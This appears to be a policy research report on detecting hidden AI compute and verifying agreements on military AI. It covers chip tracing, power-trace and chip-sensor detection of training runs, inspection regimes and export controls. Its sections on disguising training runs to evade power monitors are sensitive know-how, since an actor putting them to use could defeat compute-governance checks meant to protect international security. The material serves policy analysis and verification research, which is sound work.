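Larger training runs need fewer inspections because there are more sites to find. The US agency that oversees workplace safety does about 30,000 inspections a year, so a country could carry out most of these programmes. The exception is the smallest run, which would need up to 53,000 inspections a year for a 99 per cent chance of finding a site. The figures assume that inspectors always recognise a site when they visit it. If they recognised it only half the time, they would need roughly twice as many visits when there are many sites.

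The method depends on the cooperation of the country it covers. Parshall limits the conclusion to "the domestic case", in which the inspector trusts the meter and grid measurements. The Chinese government could use the method to find a company's unregistered cluster, and the US government could do the same at home. But the United States has no access to the meters of China's state-owned grid companies and no right to send inspectors to thousands of Chinese businesses.

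Even if Beijing agreed to share the data, it would control the meters, so it could hide military work by omitting the relevant sites or changing the readings. Parshall also leaves out power that never passes through the grid, and Scher and Thiergart think a state may be able to generate a substantial amount covertly. Grid monitoring therefore does very little to help outsiders detect a state's hidden military computers, unless they can obtain reliable data without that state's help.

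### How many chips could be missing

Researchers can use chip records to estimate an upper limit on total hidden compute, regardless of the size of each site. In Epoch AI's data, 4.5 million chips have no named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

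The bound is probably too high in one respect, because a million chips with unknown owners are likely to belong to many different companies. But it leaves out smuggled chips. In *No Red Flags*, an article for the research company SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China amount to more than 1,500 megawatts. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, that is about 1.2 million H100s, or the equivalent of more if many of the chips are newer.

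A chip's location can also be unknown even when its owner is known. The three Chinese sites described in the previous section hold only about 8 per cent of China's compute. Most of the rest is presumably in ordinary commercial data centres that nobody has tried to hide, but public records don't show how much of it the government has moved or reserved. Knowing the original buyer is of limited help if a state can requisition chips from its own companies.

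The most ambitious estimate of how much computing power China could hide comes from *Plan A* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and to let each other inspect their data centres. The group calls it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", and the scenario's estimates of covert projects don't describe any known Chinese project.

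A supplement on covert projects estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that both China's diversion and US enforcement are competent. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the United States detects the project later. One branch of the scenario uses a lower figure of about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

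Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, says the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent is near the top of the supplement's interval, so it is better read as a pessimistic case than the expected result. The forecasters had different intuitions about covert projects and still consider the estimates very uncertain.

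The percentages don't apply directly today, because the two countries have no agreement to trace each other's chips. Hiding chips would therefore be easier, but China also has less reason to try. Adding Nvidia's expected output for 2026 to the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 gives about 43 million. As a rough guide to scale, 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of that is 43,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents.

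Besides acquiring the chips, the state would have to hide the heat they produce. GB200s draw 0.66 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw 330 megawatts, more than thirty times the threshold for satellite detection. If the project avoided discovery, it could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. That would match the largest runs of mid-2026, but by 2029 the largest runs would probably be much larger.

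Astral Codex Ten reports the group's calculation that a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's compute would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. That is reassuring about the scenario's main danger, but less so about military uses that need much less compute. Even 43,000 H100-equivalents, the low figure, could train a model close to the size of Llama 3.1 in about three weeks.

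## Can outsiders tell whether a known site is training a model?

Outsiders probably can if they can meter the site's power supply or put sensors on its chips. A large training run makes a site's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Researchers recognised training in most of their 2026 tests, though the only test of a whole site was a simulation. Nobody has shown that a satellite can detect training this way. Even a perfect power reading wouldn't show whether a model was for the PLA or a chatbot company.

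### Why training leaves a pattern

The chips in a large training run work in steps. In each step, every chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange and combine their results, update the model, and start the next step together. They do little arithmetic during the exchange, so their power use drops at the same time.

In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) modelled this rhythm from published measurements. In their model, a step takes between 0.7 and 2 seconds, calculation takes up 55 to 80 per cent of that time, and power falls by about 30 per cent during the exchange. Fine-tuning steps are longer, at 1.4 to 3.3 seconds.

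The drop can be much larger. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100's power can fall by 80 per cent within milliseconds, and that a job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, has warned that a large data centre's demand may fall by 300 megawatts in moments (E&E News, *AI power demand creates 'high likelihood, high impact' grid risks*). Grid engineers study these swings because they can damage generators, so the evidence for them doesn't depend on people who want to monitor AI.

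The swings are visible from outside because the chips' power use rises and falls together. Suppose each chip's power varies by 300 watts. If 10,000 chips vary in step, the site's total varies by 3 megawatts. If they vary at unrelated times, most of the rises and falls cancel out, and the total varies by only about 300 × √10,000 watts, or 30 kilowatts. Inference is closer to the second case because users' requests arrive and finish at different times. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), inference doesn't create similar patterns.

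### A meter on the whole site

Companies keep power measurements from their data centres private, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated them. In their simulated site, one main job had 90 per cent of the peak power and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. A detector had to tell from five minutes of meter readings whether the main job was training or inference.

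A real training run doesn't keep perfect time, because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips overheat or network links become congested. The detector therefore has to follow a rhythm that drifts. It divides the readings into overlapping 16-second frames, measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame, and finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

**score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of frames**

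A training run scores highly because one strong frequency persists from frame to frame. Inference also produces strong frequencies, but they change with every frame, so a path that follows them keeps incurring the penalty. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 per cent of inference samples caused a false alarm.

At that threshold the detector found every undisguised training run when the drift was small, and 96 per cent when the drift was largest. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98 per cent of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23 per cent of those with moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detector found only a third of the runs.

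Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of disguising a run. The one that was hardest to detect hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute samples, but a day contains 288 samples. A day of inference would cause about three false alarms, while a disguised run detectable in only 5 per cent of samples would cause about 14 alarms. By combining a day's samples, they found 87 per cent of the runs with the hardest disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. Watching for longer wouldn't have caught most of the runs they missed.

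That disguise also required 93 per cent more compute to train an equally good model, and another disguise required 267 per cent more. These figures come from a model with only 30 million parameters, so they may not hold for large ones. If the 93 per cent increase did hold, a frontier run would need about 41 per cent of China's chip stock instead of 21 per cent. The fine-tuning job on sixteen H100s would take 35 hours instead of 18, which would hardly matter to a military.

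A site meter might miss that job anyway, because the job draws only 21 kilowatts, or 0.2 per cent of the power of a 10-megawatt site. In the tests that Kimpson and colleagues report against unrelated work, training made up at least half of the metered load. Their results are therefore good evidence about large training runs but almost none about the small ones that most military uses need.

The simulation also leaves doubts about false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues had to design the inference pattern themselves and couldn't check it against a real site. In a supplementary test, they ran five non-training loads with a rhythm similar to that of training, including inference requests that arrived in regular bursts. Their detectors misclassified each load as training at least 97 per cent of the time. An alarm would therefore justify investigating a site but wouldn't prove that it was training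 a model.

Data centre operators are also starting to smooth out the power swings to protect the grid. Jensen and colleagues built a battery system that spreads a sudden change over 30 seconds or more. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that does a similar job, which the company has tested on real training runs. Nvidia has built smoothing features into its GB200 systems. A meter on the grid side of such equipment might record little of the rhythm. For sites that use batteries, Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting the meter between the batteries and the chips, but the inspector would then need access further inside the site.

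### Sensors on the chips

Three other studies used real chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026), Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier to separate training from everything else, using nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time.

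The classifier mistook other work for training in about 3 per cent of samples. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips running only inference would produce about 300 false alarms at any moment, so an inspector would have to look for large groups of chips that trigger alarms together. Disguised training was easier to recognise on several chips, where detection rates were at least 99.6 per cent, than on one. The main weakness is that the operator's own software reads the measurements and could falsify them, so Rahman and Tajdari's method needs tamper-resistant chips and an authenticated connection to the inspector.

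Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that weakness by using a separate sensor. They clamped a coil around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings cover 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model's parameters, because it spends most of that step waiting for memory.

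They then made 680 recordings of disguised training. The classifier detected at least 99 per cent of the training in three of the four disguises without having been trained on that disguise. The fourth reduced detection to between 48 and 88 per cent, until they added a rule to detect the update specifically. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. At the upper end, a run would take more than three times as long.

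In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tried the opposite approach. The operator declares what a chip will do, the inspector records the current the chip draws while doing it, and a detector flags anything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model. The detector caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

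The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The remaining half-hour of inference is too short to rule out a rate as high as six false alarms an hour. The inspector also has to witness the original recording, because an operator who trains a model while it is being made can cause the detector to miss later training without any sign of a fault. An alarm means only that the work is undeclared, since the detector was also in alarm almost all the time when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI.

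| Study | Access the inspector needs | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated site | Meter on the site's power supply | At least 96% detected | 87% of runs detected within a day |
| Rahman and Tajdari, nine chip models | Trustworthy readings from inside each chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, one H200 | Sensor on the chip's supply cable | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
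| Kimpson, one H200 | Sensor on the cable and a witnessed recording of permitted work | At least 99.9% of samples detected | At least 99.9% of samples detected |

The last row looks best partly because Kimpson didn't test the disguise that reduced detection most in the two studies above it. None of the three studies on real chips tested Huawei's Ascends, which a Chinese site might well use.

### Grid data and satellites

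A grid operator already measures the power that flows to a large data centre. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, used the kind of readings that substations send once a second to look for several data centres working on one training job. Their index measures how much of the variation in power use follows a single shared pattern. For N sites with equally large swings, in which every pair has the same correlation ρ, it is:

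**index = (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ N**

The index is 0.33 for three unrelated sites and 0.87 for three sites with a correlation of 0.8. Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid with three AI data centres. It could help expose a training run that a state had split among several sites. But one reading a second is too slow to capture the ordinary rhythm of training, so the method relies on slower episodes that last 10 to 30 seconds. Training methods such as DiLoCo, in which the sites seldom exchange data, might produce few of these episodes.

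An intelligence agency that couldn't get such readings from China might hide its own meter elsewhere on the same grid. Oscillations can travel far. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2019 disturbance that spread hundreds of miles across the American grid. None of these studies tested whether an analyst could use a distant meter's readings to recognise training among all the other loads.

A thermal satellite can show that a site is busy, but it can't take readings nearly often enough to follow the changes in heat during each training step. Even the 20 passes a day that SatVu hopes for would be 72 minutes apart on average. A training run with one-second steps completes more than 4,000 steps in that time. The cooling system also evens out these brief changes before they reach the roof.

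Repeated thermal images might show whether a site gets busier during its users' waking hours, which would suggest inference. A steady load would be weaker evidence of training, because AI agents and other automated work also run at night. Outsiders need a meter or sensor at or near the site to recognise training with the methods in these studies, and a military might not allow one.

### Reinforcement learning

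These tests mostly treat training and inference as separate activities, but reinforcement learning combines them, because the model generates attempts at a problem and then learns from them. None of the four studies tested reinforcement learning on a language model.

Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and learning from it takes 6, so inference is a quarter of the computation if the model learns from every token. But inference takes up 57 per cent of the chips' time at the utilisation rates used earlier, 10 per cent for inference and 40 per cent for training. If the model learns from only a quarter of the tokens, inference's share of the time rises to 84 per cent.

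The closest evidence on detecting reinforcement learning comes from recordings in which Gargiulo and Kulp mixed parameter updates with inference. A classifier trained only on ordinary workloads recognised 80 to 100 per cent of the training when the updates changed the whole model, and 30 to 74 per cent when they changed only a small set of added parameters. The rule that looks for the update recognised at least 90 per cent in the second case. This suggests that a sensor on the right chip could recognise reinforcement learning if it ran for long enough to capture an update.

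The sensor would have to be on the right chip, though. A developer can generate the model's attempts on one group of chips and update the model on another. Sensors on the first group would correctly detect inference, even though those chips were doing more than half of the training work. If the two groups were in different buildings, a meter on the first building might never detect the rhythm of training. An agreement that restricted training but allowed inference would therefore have to specify whether generating attempts counts as training or inference, and inspectors would need to know where the attempts were sent.

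### How much computation took place

A meter is worse at measuring the amount of hidden computation than at recognising training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the energy that a machine uses:

**total energy = declared operations × energy for each + hidden operations × energy for each + overhead**

The meter shows only total energy use, and the energy per operation varies with the numbers involved and how the chip handles them. On an Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for the same type of 16-bit operation. Since honest work might use twice as much energy as expected, an operator could hide extra work within that margin.

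By one estimate, the largest amount of hidden work in the worst case is between 41 and 116 per cent of what the machine could do if it ran the declared type of operation at full speed. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work might use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster. The upper limit falls to 5.9 per cent if the inspector can repeat the declared work, observe the chip's clock speed and make further assumptions about the hidden work. Nobody can yet observe the clock speed reliably from outside.

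These figures are for one chip, and Kimpson and colleagues don't extend them to whole sites. If the figures did apply to a site with 100,000 H100s, even 5.9 per cent would be 5,900 chips, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. The 41 per cent the researchers demonstrated would be 41,000. An inspector enforcing a limit on the size of training runs therefore needs more than an electricity meter.

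### Purpose, data and abilities

A power trace shows when chips are working and when they pause. A model of a given design goes through the same steps whether it learns from tank manuals or tractor manuals, so the pattern of work and pauses is the same. The data have a small effect on energy use, although at the extremes, multiplying the most demanding numbers on an A100 took almost twice as much energy as multiplying zeros. This difference depends on patterns of bits and doesn't reveal what the data are about.

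Sensors very close to a chip can pick up far more than a site meter, because the meter adds together the power of thousands of chips. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical traces to recover the design of neural networks and reconstruct some of the text that users had typed.

Power use also reveals little about what a finished model can do. The size of a training run is a rough guide to the abilities of a model trained from scratch, but eighteen hours of fine-tuning could produce the same power trace whether the starting model was mediocre or excellent. The trace doesn't even prove that the run produced a model, since Kimpson found that the detector raised the same alarm when the chip carried out all the steps of training and then discarded every update.

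A military purpose is even harder to detect, because it may not exist until after the model is trained. Power readings from DeepSeek's data centre would have shown, at most, a commercial company training a commercial model. PLA units sought to use DeepSeek's models later, on other computers. A model trained on a military base might also be for translation or medical records. The PLA's purchasing notices are better evidence of purpose than any power readings, because they often name the task.

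## Could an agreement open military computing sites to inspection?

Two rival governments could probably put sensors and a few escorted inspectors into each other's largest military data centres if both wanted to. No treaty in force gives them that right for AI, and the sensors aren't yet secure enough to rely on against a state determined to cheat. The small computing jobs that most military uses need would fall below the limits in all the main designs for such an agreement.

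### The military exemption in AI law

AI laws so far mostly cover civilian uses. Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to private suppliers as well as armed forces, but the Act still covers systems that also have civilian users. A regulator can therefore examine a company's public chatbot but has no authority over the version the company adapts for a defence ministry.

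The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024), the first binding treaty on AI, has a broader exclusion. Article 3 reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." China belongs to neither organisation, so these texts would not bind the PLA even without the exclusions.

The AI Act's preamble describes international law as the more suitable framework for military AI. But the law of armed conflict, which governs how armed forces fight, gives foreign inspectors no right to see what a military data centre is computing.

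### What inspectors would have to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the problem into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

- the operator of a declared site really did the computation it reported;
- that computation obeyed the rules;
- no other large job ran on the same chips;
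- the state has no large collection of chips anywhere else.

A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would detect a false report 95 per cent of the time but a hidden site only 30 per cent of the time, the state will build a hidden site, and the agreement's effective detection rate will be 30 per cent. An exemption for military bases would be just as damaging, because the state could move forbidden work to a base. Even an agreement mainly about civilian AI therefore has to deal with military sites.

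Baker and colleagues try to verify only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. They list limits on large military models among the rules states might adopt, but note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Their methods would cover a 90-day run on 10,000 H100s, but not a fine-tuning job on 16 H100s.

### How much access the designs demand

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification. Each is meant to work independently, so that a state would have to defeat all of them.

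| Layer | What the inspected site must allow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips, which sign records of their own work | Approved system software that the owner can't secretly change, and perhaps new chips | Researchers have broken many such features |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Jointly vetted devices, and access to unencrypted data | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
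| Power meters and similar sensors, with partial re-runs of the declared work | Sensors on most chips and a secure room for the re-runs | Small undeclared jobs fit within the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Regular private meetings between staff and inspectors | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Questions to staff on agreed subjects | Staff can lie |
| Intelligence agencies | Nothing | Nobody outside the agencies knows how well it works |

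At a classified site, the staff-based layers would probably be weakest. Militaries vet people for loyalty and tell them only what they need to know, and a foreign government's invitation to report violations would look like an attempt to recruit spies. The first three layers depend less on staff, but they require the site to keep training data so that inspectors' computers can check it. Baker and colleagues give classified intelligence as an example of data that would be dangerous to store. They would protect it mainly with technology that lets a computer test the data without showing it to a person.

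*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* emphasises that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to ensure that none leave. Alternatively, a chip could prove its location by how quickly it answers servers around the world. A military would much prefer this method because it might reveal only the chip's general area, but it fails if the owner extracts the secret key that identifies the chip.

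Inspectors could also prevent large training runs without seeing any code, by letting each group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly internally but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The slow connection is enough for a chatbot's text but not for the volume of updates that chips exchange in a large training run. A military that used its site for inference could accept this limit fairly easily, but one that wanted to train a large model could not. Scher and Thiergart expect well-resourced states to try to cheat, so the methods they describe have to work at government sites too.

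The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty demands the most access. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would make states declare every cluster with more computing power or memory than sixteen H100s. The register would give each cluster's location and, where available, the chips' serial numbers, and states would update it every 90 days. The rules on training depend on the size of the run:

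| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and the operator must disclose its code and data |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |

Further training of a model that existed before the treaty would have a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP.

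The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s would be exactly at the limit and would not have to declare them. The sixteen H200s that Northwestern Polytechnical University rented would exceed the limit if they were in one building, because they have about 2,250 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 for sixteen H100s. The fine-tuning job from earlier sections takes about a twenty-fourth of the computation that needs approval.

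The draft agreement doesn't exempt military sites, but it would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive ones and rely more on automated checks there. If those checks could not provide enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues admit that different rules for different sites might seem unfair and make the agreement harder to accept.

The provision for surprise inspections has a larger gap, because either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own base. A state could request an inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of approval, but approval requires consensus on a council whose first members are those two countries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's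 council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. Even so, no state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

### Why openness can weaken the inspected state

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is the information that inspectors gather by accident. A visit to check a base for banned weapons can also reveal how to attack it. An agreement needs enough openness to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement.

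Their model shows how much openness the first requirement takes. Suppose that a secret programme has a chance λ of succeeding in a given period, and that the other state has a chance τ of detecting it in that period if it fails. If we ignore the lower value of later gains, the agreement deters cheating when:

**[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k**

S is the value the agreement creates, which is the most a cheat can lose. G is how much better off a cheat is if it succeeds than if it is caught, and k is the cost of the programme. If λ is 0.1, S is 10, k is 1 and G is 60, the chance of detection must be at least 44 per cent. If G rises to 90, it must be at least 78 per cent.

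A military that expects only a better planning aid from cheating therefore needs much less monitoring than one that expects a decisive advantage. If inspections revealed nothing of value except whether a state was cheating, the two states could always reach an agreement by allowing more inspections, however strong the temptation to cheat. The model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, which is optimistic for AI because the power sensors in the previous section sometimes misclassified other work as training.

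Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between openness and security to be worst when the restricted activity is small, resembles civilian work or takes place among other secrets. Military AI can fit all three descriptions. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe a related dilemma in which states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. A large AI cluster is easy to see, but the same chips may serve chatbot users and intelligence analysts on the same day.

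In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, writes that besides the size of a training run, an inspector of such a cluster might learn such things as how quickly the state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would make this problem worse because its technical body would have to give everything it learned to both Washington and Beijing. The treaty would also allow military strikes on forbidden AI projects as a last resort, so the register of sites could serve as a list of targets.

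Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that deterrence and protective construction can reduce the danger. This answer is fair for a 100-megawatt site, which satellites would probably find anyway, but weaker for a small command centre whose location is still secret.

In Coe and Vaynman's account, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, most of all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security. American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. But senior US officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Similarly, a government that refused to open a military data centre might be hiding a forbidden training run or just protecting other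 secrets.

One way to reduce the conflict is to inspect production instead of military sites. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on producing nuclear material is easier to check than a ban on turning it into weapons, because production takes place at a few large plants while weapons work could happen at many bases. For AI, this would mean following chips from the factory. Wasil and colleagues include inspections of chip factories among their methods, and the draft treaty would track each new chip until it reached a declared site. This exposes fewer military secrets, but it can't account for the roughly 3 million H100-equivalents already in China.

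### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so each side would sometimes need to inspect the site. According to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

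Suppose that instruments recorded fifty unexplained tremors in a year, ten of which were secret tests, and that inspectors chose which ones to investigate at random. Three inspections would have about a 50 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have an 81 per cent chance. If there had been only one secret test, the chances would be 6 and 14 per cent. Seven inspections were clearly better than three, but seismologists could not say whether an 81 per cent chance was good enough.

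The outcome fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, because the two governments banned the tests they could detect without visiting each other. The argument over the number of visits fits less well. Khrushchev had already accepted some foreign inspectors, so fear of spying doesn't fully explain why four more visits a year were unacceptable.

Drawing on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley thinks politics decides how much checking is enough. Opponents of the test ban could always point to a way of cheating that inspectors might miss, such as muffling an explosion in a huge underground cavity. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic politics is a problem only because the checks that would satisfy the sceptics are too dangerous to accept.

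For AI, Daley expects the two problems to make each other worse. A state that fears spying gives inspectors less data, and the remaining doubt leads the other side's sceptics to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI adds to the problem because a state can store records that look harmless today and learn more from them later. The draft treaty's limit of twenty surprise inspections per country each year would invite the same kind of argument that three and seven did. Twenty could be plenty if inspectors had good intelligence about where to look, but would achieve almost nothing as a random search for small hidden sites.

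Daley also doubts that the leading country would join an agreement if it expected its lead to be decisive. An agreement is most likely when both sides fear surprise more than they hope for victory. They might then agree only to warn each other of large training runs, which is a smaller commitment than limiting them.

### Nuclear inspections that protected secrets

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is the best precedent for inspections at a rival's military sites. The United States first proposed inspecting missile plants "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own. The final arrangement kept inspectors outside the plants. At a Soviet missile factory, American inspectors watched the gate, and a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Scher and colleagues note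 that the treaty allowed inspections for thirteen years and let inspectors weigh vehicles and sometimes X-ray them.

A power meter at the fence of a military data centre would be similar. But a missile has to leave the factory to be useful, while a military can train and use a model in the same building. The banned missiles also differed physically from the permitted ones, whereas a meter can help show whether a training run is large but not whether it is for weapons.

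Later treaties brought inspectors closer. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. They could also use a radiation detector to confirm that an object was not nuclear. These visits stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed under the treaty, because relations had collapsed by the time visits were possible again.

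The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has much more equipment in use, including more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires these checks only in states without nuclear weapons, and mostly at civilian plants. The United States and China accept them voluntarily at civilian sites of their choice. The IAEA's record shows that remote equipment can work for decades in many countries, but gives little indication of whether a nuclear power would allow it on a military base. The 2015 agreement with Iran likewise provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, as Coe and Vaynman note.

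### Sensors that report only agreed facts

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a machine that could check nuclear material from weapons without revealing the weapons' design. It measured the material inside a sealed system and showed only a green or a red light. Engineers demonstrated prototypes, but the three parties never put the machine into use.

Baker and colleagues propose something similar for AI. The inspecting state would supply a small group of computers, and the inspected state would control the room around them. Code, data and sensor readings could enter, but only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" could leave. To make sure the sensors weren't spying devices, both states would use the same published design, keep the sensors off the internet and take a random sample of them apart.

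Such a system could make theft of a model practically impossible. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up about 1.1 trillion bits. If one pass-or-fail answer left the room each day, sending that much would take about 3 billion years. More detailed answers, such as the amount of computation each day, would still not leak the model but could reveal when a military was preparing something. Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check exactly what the system collected, kept and passed on. He says it is still conjecture that this could work against a hostile government.

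A neutral organisation could run the computers, but both states would have to trust it. The infiltration of inspection teams in Iraq is a reason to doubt that they would.

The technology is at very different stages:

- **Cameras, seals and inspectors.** These are ready now, but they demand the most physical access.
- **Secure features in today's AI chips.** Britain's AI Security Institute has tried them in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic, where nobody had much reason to cheat. Against a state they are probably too weak. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of the technology.
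- **Separate secure processors attached to existing chips.** *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.
- **Power sensors.** These recognise training well in laboratory tests, but nobody has shown that they work across a real data centre. A precise check may need one on nearly every chip.

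A military data centre with 77,000 H100s, the minimum size of the Pentagon's planned national centres, might therefore need tens of thousands of sensors that both governments had examined. Replacing insecure chips would cost even more, about $2.3 billion for that one site at the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues assume.

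## What can governments do?

No policy that governments are considering would stop a military from fine-tuning a model on sixteen chips already in its country. Governments can make large training runs harder for a rival, mainly by limiting how many AI chips it can make or buy. They can also find out more about the chips it has. These two aims often conflict, because outsiders know most about the chips they sold.

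The Institute for Progress (IFP) combines both aims in an August 2026 report. Seven of the report's 23 recommendations deal with China's compute and models or with American knowledge of them. They cover chipmaking tools, chips, distillation, a register of American chips, talks with Beijing and two kinds of intelligence work. IFP wrote the report with the automation of AI research in mind, rather than military AI. In July, over 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of deliberately pacing that automation, and IFP wants a longer American lead so that there is time to do this. That lead depends on frontier-scale compute, but most military uses need much less.

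### Chipmaking tools and memory

SMIC makes Huawei's Ascends with deep-ultraviolet immersion machines, which print circuits through a thin layer of water. The Dutch company ASML makes the best ones. A standard rule in optics gives the finest line that such a machine can print in one pass:

**finest line ≈ 0.28 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture**

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. Water raises it from about 0.93 to 1.35, so with 193-nanometre light the finest line shrinks from 58 to 40 nanometres. SMIC prints advanced chips in several passes because they need finer lines than that. Without immersion machines it would need even more passes, and each one adds cost and defects.

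IFP calls these machines the most significant chokepoint in making AI chips, and notes that the controls on them don't yet cover all of China. The MATCH Act would extend the controls, and the US administration would have to persuade allied governments to adopt matching rules or impose its own. BIS could also tighten the controls without a new law.

Congressional leaders have agreed to include three measures on chips in the annual defence bill. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) lists the MATCH Act as one of three measures that Congress is likely to pass by the end of the year. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December and that the House could vote that week. Congress has passed an annual defence bill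 every year for more than half a century.

The MATCH Act would reduce ASML's sales in China and could strain relations with the Netherlands. When Congress moved to include the measures in July, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

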